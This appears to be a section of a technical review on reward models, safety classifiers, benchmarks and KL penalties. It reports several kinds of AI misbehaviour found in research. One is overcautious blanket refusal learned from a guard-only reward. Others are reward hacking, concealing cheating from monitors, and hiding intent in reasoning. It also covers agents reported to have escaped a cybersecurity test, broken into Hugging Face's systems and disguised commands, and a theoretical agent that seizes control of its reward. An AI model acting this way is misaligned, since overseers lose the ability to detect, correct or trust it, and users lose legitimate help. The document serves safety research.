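The original RewardBench, which Lambert and others published in 2024, tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. RewardBench 2 mostly uses one good response and three bad ones, which lowers the accuracy of guessing to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For example, if a prompt in the last area asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score any correct colour above a wrong answer without strongly favouring red over green.

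About 70% of the prompts came from real users' unpublished conversations with chatbots. Malik and colleagues also removed prompts that overlapped with 20 common tests of finished models, since otherwise a reward model might do well on both simply because it had seen the same questions. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the new version than on the original. Researchers still use both versions, and *RM-OPD* (October 2026) included them among its eight test suites.

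Malik and colleagues found signs that developers had tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. Scores on that benchmark and its successor agreed less closely for outside reward models than for the team's own, which it had not tuned to either benchmark. Goodhart's law therefore applies to the benchmark developers would use to choose a shared reward model, as well as to the reward model itself.

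The overall ranking is also a poor guide for choosing a safety anchor. The 21 leading models in the 2025 results scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on safety, while their scores on precise instructions ranged from 35.0% to 66.3%. Differences in overall rank therefore come largely from abilities other than safety. Skywork's top model scored 96.7% on safety, or about 15 mistakes in 450 prompts. That looks excellent for labelling a fixed set of responses, but it is less reassuring for supplying rewards, given the risk of overoptimisation.

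### Do the scores predict the trained model?

Malik and colleagues tested two uses of reward models. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose, so the benchmark accounted for about three quarters of the variation in quality.

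Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. The team used 17 of the reward models to train the same model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training with a very poor reward model gave poor results, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60.

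Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that when they came from a different lineage than the policy model. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same Llama base model and differ only in their post-training, yet reward models that started from the Instruct version often failed to improve Tulu. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

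Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the best reward model's recipe rather than use the model itself. This is a serious problem for sharing, because leading developers' base models have much less in common than two descendants of Llama, so one public reward model might suit none of them. If each company instead follows a public recipe on its own base model, it gets a better fit, but the companies no longer share a common measure. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same preferences can disagree when their base models differ.

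The experiment covered one small policy model, and only reward models that divide text into tokens the same way, so the penalty for mismatched lineages could be smaller in other settings. Other studies disagree about how well reward benchmarks predict results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.77 between its own benchmark and performance after training, as measured by human preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, reported a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older sources of test data. The tasks differ too much to rank the figures together, but a developer choosing a shared reward model would be unwise to skip a trial training run because the benchmark score was high.

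### AILuminate, a benchmark with a secret judge

AILuminate tests finished chatbots. The industry consortium MLCommons developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, and Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0. It covers 12 hazards in three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
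- Nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which some products may legitimately provide.

For most crimes, a response may describe the act but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Specialised advice on medicine, law, finance or elections passes if it includes a disclaimer anywhere, and annotators don't check whether the advice is correct. A model trained to satisfy this rule could learn to add a disclaimer to dangerous medical advice without changing the advice.

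MLCommons commissioned 24,000 prompts and split them at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts imitate a user who asks directly for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, but the official set is secret. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check whether developers have fitted their models to the old ones.

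The judge is a group of language models whose verdicts MLCommons combines. Some are guard models with extra training on human labels, and others are general models with careful instructions. MLCommons won't reveal which models it uses, what it trained them on or how it combines them, because a developer could attach the same judge to a chatbot, block everything it flagged and get a perfect score. The judge is a working example of a held-out evaluator. Like the hidden reward model that the LessWrong commenter proposed, it is closed to public audit to keep developers from gaming it.

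Keeping the judge secret may give less protection than it appears to, because Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma were all candidates for the role. A chatbot trained against one of them might have learned to exploit errors that the secret judge shares. Outsiders can't check whether this has happened, but extra training and combining several models should make it less likely.

Grades depend on $S$, the percentage of responses that break the rules, and mostly on how it compares with a reference:

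$$S^{*} = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

The reference score is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. If that score is 2% bad responses, a chatbot gets "Very Good" at 1% or less, "Good" between 1% and 3%, "Fair" from 3% up to 6%, and "Poor" at 6% or more. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, which is at most 0.1%, or 12 bad responses in 12,000. An unchanged chatbot can therefore drop a grade when small open models improve.

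Ghosh and colleagues designed the judge to miss as few bad responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many good ones. They acknowledge that the margin of error can span several grades. Version 1.0 tests only single exchanges in English and leaves out expert attackers. In a related pilot study, the company PRISM Eval used an automated tool to improve its attack prompts, which raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would resist a determined attacker.

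MLCommons' hazard list has probably influenced training more than the benchmark has. Llama Guard 4 uses its categories, and Abdelnasser and colleagues report that several leading labs refer to them, though many organisations still have their own. A common list makes results easier to compare, but two classifiers that both have a hate category can still define it differently.

### Downloads and documented use

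Download figures are large but hard to interpret. A download could be for a student's test, a website's moderation system or a training run, and an automated system may fetch the same file many times. Chang and colleagues reported more than 40,000 monthly downloads for gpt-oss-safeguard within about six weeks of its release, and 90.5 million for an image classifier from FalconsAI that detects sexual content. Skywork's older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, had the most downloads of the dedicated reward models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* considered.

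"Filtering" is ambiguous too. In work on guard models it usually means blocking messages in a running product, not selecting training data. The table sorts some documented uses by what the model actually did:

| Model | User | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Developers of Apertus | Reward |
| Qwen3Guard | Its own developer, in an experiment | Reward |
| Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard | Abdelnasser and colleagues | Check on finished Arabic models |
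| gpt-oss-safeguard | Companies at a child-safety hackathon | Trial of a deployment check |
| OpenAI's child-safety classifier | Early partners, including the company fal | Deployment check |

At the hackathon described in Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026), participants tried using gpt-oss-safeguard to detect adults who groom children online. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the child-safety classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Neither of these valuable uses involves training a model.

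Apertus, an open model family from Switzerland, is the clearest case of one developer training on another's public reward model. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers collected several responses to each prompt, scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and trained Apertus on the scores. Skywork had trained that reward model on 26 million comparisons, far more than most open projects could afford to collect, so reusing it reduced development costs.

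Apertus doesn't descend from Llama, so this is the kind of mismatch that hurt results in Malik and colleagues' experiment. But the Apertus developers scored a fixed set of responses in advance, so the model couldn't produce new text for the reward model to overrate. They also used the public reward model only for uncontroversial prompts, where they thought most people would agree on what makes an answer good. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next version, describes a separate final stage that trains the model to follow a written charter. A developer can apparently use a shared reward model to score general quality and still keep control over contested values, though the shared model then covers only the easier part of the problem.

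It is unclear whether any leading closed developer trains with another organisation's public reference model, because these companies publish little about their reward models. They do use outside classifiers in their products. OpenAI (2025) reports that it uses Safer, a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn, to detect and report child sexual abuse material. It lists Safer under real-time detection, separately from training-data filtering.

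## What happens when a model is trained against a public classifier or reward model?

Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small language model twice on the verdicts of Qwen3Guard, its own public safety classifier, with a different reward each time. One reward produced a model that refused almost every test prompt, and the other produced a model that refused almost none.

### One classifier, two rewards

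*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two reward rules used to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. Under the guard-only rule, a response earned a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise, including when the label was "controversial".

The hybrid rule added WorldPM, a reward model that scores helpfulness. With $h$ for WorldPM's score, the reward was

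$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward was at most −10 for an unsafe response and at most −5 for a refusal. Every training prompt was harmful, so the reward penalized even justified refusals. The model earned the most reward by writing a helpful response that Qwen3Guard would still pass.

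The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped those whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because the model learns nothing from a prompt when every response gets the same reward. That left 13,700 prompts for training with reasoning and 6,700 without. If Qwen3Guard did this sorting, as seems likely, training would have skipped any prompt on which it wrongly rated all eight responses safe.

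For testing, the team used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from the same dataset. WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, judged safety, and WildGuard counted refusals. These are the results when the model answered directly:

| Training | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only reward | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
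| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The results with reasoning were similar. The refusal rate reached 95.2% under the guard-only reward. Under the hybrid reward, safety reached 97.4% as measured by WildGuard and 83.4% as measured by the other judge.

The model learned to refuse because refusals are nearly always safe and the guard-only reward didn't penalise them. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, found something similar with a much cruder reward. They trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The reward didn't penalise missing answers, and Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering can be the best strategy under such a reward. They can't rule out another explanation, that responses grew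 until the length limit cut off the answer at the end.

The 96.6% figure is ambiguous because the technical report doesn't specify whether it covers all the test prompts or only the harmful ones. If it covers all 2,210, the model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or 64%. If it covers only the harmful ones, many developers would be happy with it. Either way, the model did not refuse everything, since its score on competition mathematics rose from 19.1 to 19.5 and its win rate on a general chat benchmark fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. It probably learned to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak, which is bad for a novelist or a security researcher but much less drastic than blanket refusal.

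### Where the remaining harm went

The hybrid model appears much safer when judged by WildGuard, which rated 1.9% of its responses unsafe, than by Qwen3-235B, which rated 13.5% unsafe, seven times as many. The two judges already disagreed before training, when WildGuard rated 35.3% of responses unsafe and Qwen3-235B rated 52.5%. Training reduced the unsafe rate by about 95% according to WildGuard but only 74% according to Qwen3-235B.

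Part of the gap may come from different standards. The hybrid formula penalises "unsafe" responses, but the technical report doesn't say whether it also penalises "controversial" ones, as the guard-only rule does. If it doesn't, the model could give borderline answers without penalty that a stricter judge would reject. Some of the gap could also be real harm that Qwen3Guard misses. Qwen models produced many of the labels that Qwen3Guard learned from, so a Qwen judge might share its errors, and 13.5% could be too low. No human graded the responses, so the experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

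Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, looked directly for this kind of leftover harm. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using rewards from WildGuard, a public classifier from a different developer. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus WildGuard's estimated probability that the response was harmful. Two runs looked successful on HarmBench, a standard safety test, where they cut the success rate of attacks from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%.

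Other safety measurements got worse. The model's score on StrongREJECT, a second safety test where lower is better, rose from 0.018 to 0.046 in one run and 0.031 in the other. Lee and colleagues also used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which played no part in the reward, to look for harmful responses that WildGuard had confidently passed. These responses rose as a share of all responses to harmful prompts in both runs, though only one increase, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was statistically significant. Most of them opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 of them unsafe, so a developer using it as the independent check would have missed the problem.

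Most of the study used Jev, a commercial classifier that also returns a probability. When that probability was the reward, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs, as measured by Qwen3Guard. In the main run, they fell from 1.48% of responses to 0.54%. But the harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so the harm it missed made up a growing share of what remained. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration", and use "escape" only when the amount of missed harm grows.

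Escape did occur when they changed only the form of the reward, giving 1 if Jev put the chance of harm below 50% and 0 otherwise. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, although attack success on HarmBench still fell to about 16%. A yes-or-no reward often gives all eight responses to a prompt the same score, and 92% of groups of responses to harmful prompts gave no training signal, compared with 70–75% with a probability reward. Qwen3Guard's guard-only reward was also yes-or-no, so developers training on a public classifier should probably use its probabilities instead.

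Lee and colleagues also had people check 200 responses from two of the Jev runs. In the final human labels, only 13.3% of the responses that Qwen3Guard flagged and Jev confidently passed were harmful, so the automated judges had overstated the missed harm seven- to ninefold. The two annotators often disagreed, which suggests that many of these responses are borderline for people too. Qwen3-235B may well have overstated the harm in the hybrid model in the same way, so the 13.5% figure is best treated as a reason to get human labels.

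### The overoptimisation curve

Both experiments trained for a fixed time and compared results before and after. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured changes during training. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score throughout. Both the gold and proxy scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

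Two simple formulas fit the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to each reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the formula gives no gain over the untrained model. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. None of these points can be identified from the proxy score.

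Proxies did better when they were larger or had more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was barely better than guessing. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy faster, as policy models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Those were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that could manipulate a reward deliberately.

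*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, produces a similar decline, sometimes before the model has finished one pass through its training data.

Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy model may drift by at most $K$ nats, then in their mathematical model the gain in true quality is at most

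$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Each half of the bound has an intuitive reason. A model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on rare, excellent responses. And $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ responses, the best of which is only moderately better than average, because the maximum of a bell curve grows very slowly with the size of the sample.

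Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxies. The team selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a new one, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

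If the formula holds, pooling data between companies would improve a shared reward model less than supporters of pooling might hope. Skywork's 26 million comparisons are 325 times as many as the 80,000 in its earlier dataset, but with $p$ at 1 they raise the bound by only about 22%. Pooling could still help by covering more languages and subjects. Under the same formula, the sensible limit on drift is about $\log(pM)$, so a publisher could give every developer a rough idea of when to stop training by disclosing how many comparisons it used.

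### What publication and wide use add

A private reward model has all of these problems too. Nobody appears to have trained the same model against the same reward twice, once with the reward kept private and once with it published, so estimates of the added harm from publication rest on argument and scattered evidence.

The first addition is more total optimisation. In theory, training multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is again the constant from the training objective. If a second developer starts from the first developer's model and trains on the same reward, the factors multiply to $\exp(2\beta r)$. Suppose 70% of the original model's responses are safe, 29% are harmful and flagged by the shared classifier, and 1% are harmful but pass it. Passing the classifier earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 2.

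| Stage | Safe | Harmful and flagged | Harmful and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| After the first developer | 93.4% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| After the second developer | 97.9% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Total harm falls from 30% to 2.1%, but the share of it that the classifier flags also falls, from 97% to about 35%. The second developer's KL penalty does not reveal this, because it measures drift from the first developer's model rather than from the original. Many companies build on each other's open weights, so this could easily happen without anyone planning it.

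A company also optimises against a public classifier if it releases whichever finished model the classifier rates safest, and companies can do this on a large scale. Hochberg (2026) points out in *Fixed or just hidden?* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4.

Publication also helps people, and perhaps models, to game the measure. The earlier worry was about writers who tune their wording to suit it, but AI agents can study a measure too. Hochberg describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had read the benchmark's paper and code to work out how they would be scored, and they searched Hugging Face's systems for solutions and details of the scorer. They wrongly believed that the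 scorer would audit their transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, they had disguised some of their commands. Gao and colleagues could assume in 2022 that a language model would not study its own reward, but that assumption no longer looks safe.

The slowest effect is on training data. If many developers train their products against the same classifier, much of the text those products produce will pass it, and some of that text will end up in other developers' training sets. If nearly all the text in a set passes, filtering it with the classifier removes very little. New models would also score well on the classifier before anyone had done any safety work on them. Something similar happened with the toxicity classifier Perspective, which was used to evaluate models it had helped shape, as a later section describes. The risk grows with adoption, so a classifier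 could work well for its first few users and then become steadily less informative.

### Can penalties teach a model to hide?

Hochberg's main subject is a more troubling possibility, that punishing detected misbehaviour encourages misbehaviour that is harder to detect. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task can't be solved. Finishing a task pays 1, whether or not the agent cheated, unless a monitor detects the cheating and cancels the reward. The monitor detects open cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with the lower probability $d_K$. Cheating costs $k$, and concealing it costs a further $c$. The expected payoffs are

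$$u_{\text{open}} = 1 - d_O - k \qquad\qquad u_{\text{concealed}} = 1 - d_K - c - k$$

Concealment is better than open cheating when $d_O - d_K > c$. On a task the agent can't solve honestly, concealment is also better than giving up, which yields 0, unless $d_K > 1 - c - k$.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and both costs are 0.05. The agent's expected gain is then 0.05 from open cheating and 0.60 from concealed cheating. The developer would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to make it unprofitable. As the agent switched from open to concealed cheating, the monitor's alerts would fall by two thirds, and the developer might conclude that the penalty had worked.

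In this model, "concealed" behaviour is behaviour that the monitor detects less often, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. Llama's responses that opened with a refusal and then answered the harmful request would count as concealed. In the same model, a penalty can still be enough to make the agent stop cheating if it expects honest effort to succeed.

These results come from derivations and simulations with parameters chosen for illustration. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 real training runs from an earlier project, with more mixed results. The project had rewarded language models for passing a visible coding test and penalised them when a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, detected deception. A large gap between results on the visible test and the full set of tests was the sign of bad behaviour. Gaps of more than 30 percentage points occurred in 72%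 of the runs without a penalty, and in 53%, 34% and 14% of runs as the penalty increased. Stronger penalties went with less bad behaviour in these runs, although the theory might lead a reader to fear the opposite.

The same runs also show that a good score guarantees little. The probe gave 119 of them a low deception score, but 75 of those still had a gap of more than 10 points. Hochberg then applied the probe to a frozen copy of the original model processing the same text, because training could not have altered that copy. This check removed 52 runs, but 33 of the remaining 67 still had large gaps, which only the full tests found.

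Hochberg also cites an experiment in which a second model read a reasoning model's thoughts and triggered a penalty for cheating. After limited training, the reasoning model was more capable and better behaved. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. OpenAI cites this danger as its reason for leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

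One way to reduce the incentive to hide cheating is to stop rewarding the cheating, for example by repairing the flawed test that rewarded it. Another is to reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task can't be done. The equivalent in safety training is to reward justified refusals. Beam's safety judge did that, but the hybrid reward for Qwen3-4B penalized the model for refusing harmful requests, and the highest-scoring alternative was an answer that Qwen3Guard would pass.

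### How well the remedies work

The other remedies depend on a held-out evaluator. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job and their developers should share methods, but that one can't replace the other. A learned measure tracks human preferences well on common inputs and badly on rare ones. Training against it pushes a model towards cases where the measure is wrong, and if the same measure then grades the model, those cases get high scores.

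Hochberg gives a simple calculation for comparing two monitors. If the training monitor catches a share $d_K$ of concealed misbehaviour, the independent one catches a larger share $d'_K$, and concealed misbehaviour occurs in a share $\kappa$ of cases, the independent monitor will flag more cases by

$$(d'_K - d_K)\,\kappa$$

If one monitor detects 60% of concealed misbehaviour and another detects 30%, and such misbehaviour occurs in one case in ten, the shares of cases they flag differ by three percentage points. This assumes that the monitors are otherwise equally accurate. A stricter monitor would also flag more cases, which makes the gap between WildGuard and Qwen3-235B hard to interpret. If both monitors miss the same kind of misbehaviour, the difference is zero however often the model misbehaves in that way.

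Public classifiers share blind spots. On a set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 that were harmful. Lee and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of these and WildGuard missed 16. If Jev's and Llama Guard's errors were independent, they would have shared only about 3 misses. In the human audit, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are much stronger models, each caught only one of ten responses that people labelled harmful and Jev had passed. A second classifier is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, and people would need to regularly check a sample of the responses that a shared reference model passes.

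Replacing the anchor regularly helps, but only to a point. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. The benefits are smaller in practice. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, but that some ways of starting each new round often failed to recover from early damage. Wang and colleagues report that the gains diminish with each round.

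A new version of a classifier may also behave much like the old one. When Jev's makers updated it, the number of confident misses on the labelled test set went from 30 to 29. Retraining on the old data might change very little, so whoever maintains a shared model would have to collect examples of what its users' models had learned to exploit. Rechecking a new version is cheap, as Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for 14 cents. Gehrmann warns that researchers may instead keep using an outdated default because everyone else does. A shared model would be prone to this, since each update breaks comparisons with earlier results.

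Combining signals works best when they measure different things. Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts, and Llama's attack success rate fell to 1.7% and 3.3% in the two runs. Judges preferred its answers to the original model's more than half the time, compared with about a quarter to a third without the helpfulness reward. The other model they trained, Qwen2.5-7B, improved but remained less helpful than before training. Over-refusal on borderline prompts persisted in some runs. Adding a second safety judge for uncertain cases made Llama refuse more harmless requests without clearly improving safety.

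In Hochberg's model, several monitors can deter concealment if together they catch enough of it. In the earlier example, where each monitor catches 30% and the developer needs more than 90%, this would take seven monitors with independent errors. Real classifiers make overlapping errors, so the developer would probably need more than seven. A more promising approach is to combine monitors that look at different evidence, such as a model's reasoning, the code it changes and its results on hidden tests. A later section covers ensembles of reward models.

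The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the quality available at a given distance from the starting model, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. Because the public score keeps rising, the developer needs a held-out evaluator to tell when quality has peaked. But each time the developer uses that evaluator to choose a checkpoint, they also optimise a little against it. Lee and colleagues found that checkpoints from the same run differed more than their training methods did, so the best-scoring of many checkpoints could easily have come out ahead by luck.

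The held-out evaluator also has to stay hidden, like AILuminate's reserve prompts and the test model in the LessWrong commenter's proposal. The training model in that proposal is public, and secrecy wouldn't protect the anchor anyway, because developers will exploit any reward they train on for long enough. Hochberg similarly recommends that incident reports omit details of monitors that a model could use to evade them. Gehrmann argues for public standards and transparency about the policy behind any model that decides what is offensive or undesirable. An organisation running both an anchor and an evaluator could reasonably publish the anchor's weights, the written policy and the evaluator's measured error rates, and keep the evaluator's weights and test prompts secret. Outside auditors would then need confidential access to the evaluator, because a developer that failed its test would have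 good reason to ask whether the evaluator was wrong.

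## Can a shared reference policy keep trained models close to safe behaviour?

A classifier penalises only the harm it detects, but a penalty for drifting from a reference policy applies to any response that the reference would rarely give, so it needs no definition of harm. If every developer penalised drift from the same well-audited policy, behaviour that is very rare in that policy might stay rare in all their models, including kinds of harm that no classifier covers.

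The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* describes a machine that has to get an elderly woman out of a burning building and does so by blowing the building up. The post suggests that limiting how far each update changes a model's behaviour makes such solutions less likely, because training then mostly strengthens actions the model already takes.

The KL penalty also rules out any response to which the reference gives a probability of exactly zero, because the penalty is infinite for a model that has any chance of producing it. But language models give almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so the protection depends on how large the penalty is for responses that are rare under the reference.

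### The price of a rare action

Suppose the reference answers a prompt harmfully with probability $q$ and the trained model does so with probability $p$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence exactly into one part for the balance between bad and good responses and further parts for changes within each group. Those further parts are never negative, so the divergence is at least

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

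If the reference takes a harmful action once in 1,000 times and the trained model always takes it, the KL divergence from the reference is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. This figure depends only on how rare the action was under the reference, so it is the same for an odd greeting as for instructions for making a nerve agent if the reference was equally unlikely to produce them. Raising the harmful share from 0.1% to 1% gives a divergence of only 0.014 nats, and raising it from 0.1% to 10% gives 0.37.

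A strong enough penalty would still work. With $\beta$ at 2 and rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of any kind of response by at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so a harmful action that starts at 0.1% ends at no more than 0.73%. Recent recipes use far weaker penalties. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, gives the penalty a weight of 0.005 and later 0.001. In the notation used here, those weights correspond very roughly to $\beta$ of 200 and 1,000, and a limit of $e^{200}$ is no limit at all. (The conversion is only rough because such recipes also rescale the rewards and may average the penalty over tokens.)

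Developers usually track the average KL divergence, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on behaviour. If the average is $k$ nats, the overall rate of harmful answers can change by at most

$$|p - q| \le \sqrt{k/2}$$

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference still allows the probability of a behaviour to change by up to about 10 percentage points. For example, a change from 50% to 60% is a divergence of about 0.02 nats. The 10-point limit is too pessimistic for rare harms, since the same divergence can raise a rate of 0.1% only to about 1.2%. But a low average across prompts can hide a large change on one of them. A model could match the reference on 344 prompts out of 345, always give a harmful answer on the other that the reference gives only once in 1,000 times, and still average 0.02 nats.

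At 2 nats, Pinsker's bound reaches 100 percentage points, so it no longer rules out any change in behaviour. Training easily moves a model that far. Picking the best of 20 responses moves it by about 2 nats, and the main experiment described below allowed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The penalty also adds up over tokens, so changing a few decisive tokens raises it only slightly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that when models earn reward for final answers that agree with the majority of their own attempts, training favours changing the final answer and leaving the reasoning alone, because each altered step of reasoning would add to the penalty. Similarly, a model could write an ordinary paragraph about a medicine and change only the dose. A reply to the forum post argues that the penalty keeps sentences sounding natural, but a model can still plan in "long beautiful paragraphs"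 that lead to blatant reward hacking.

### Close to an imitation, far from the original

These calculations assume that the reference policy is trustworthy. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the reference policy usually only imitates a trustworthy one. A base model learns to predict what people write, so it approximates the trusted policy, which is the people themselves.

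Training a model to predict people keeps the KL divergence from the people to the imitation small, and the penalty in reinforcement learning keeps the divergence from the trained model to the imitation small. Together these do not ensure that the trained model is close to the people. Suppose people never take some action that the imitation takes 1% of the time, and the two otherwise match. The divergence from the people to the imitation is then only 0.01 nats. A trained model that copies the imitation exactly incurs no penalty, yet the divergence from the trained model to the people is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

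The main theorem describes how a capable agent could exploit this gap, but it needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable policy, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates on a record of human actions. It also assumes that the agent can find policies that earn nearly the maximum reward. The result is alarming only if the reward is also flawed, so that near-maximal reward is dangerous. For example, the agent might earn it by seizing control of whatever sets its reward.

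For any policy that the imitator considers, there is a second policy that behaves identically until some unprecedented event happens and then pursues maximum reward. If specifying the event, the reward and a few other details takes $\Delta$ extra bits of program, the second policy's prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Both policies make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights. An agent that switches to the second policy's behaviour when the event happens therefore incurs a total KL penalty of at most about $\Delta \log 2$ nats over the rest of its life. If $\Delta$ were 30, that would be about 21 nats.

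More human data would rule out more events, but this helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within a modest KL budget, but not that real training would find it. It also assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor, which no real language model is.

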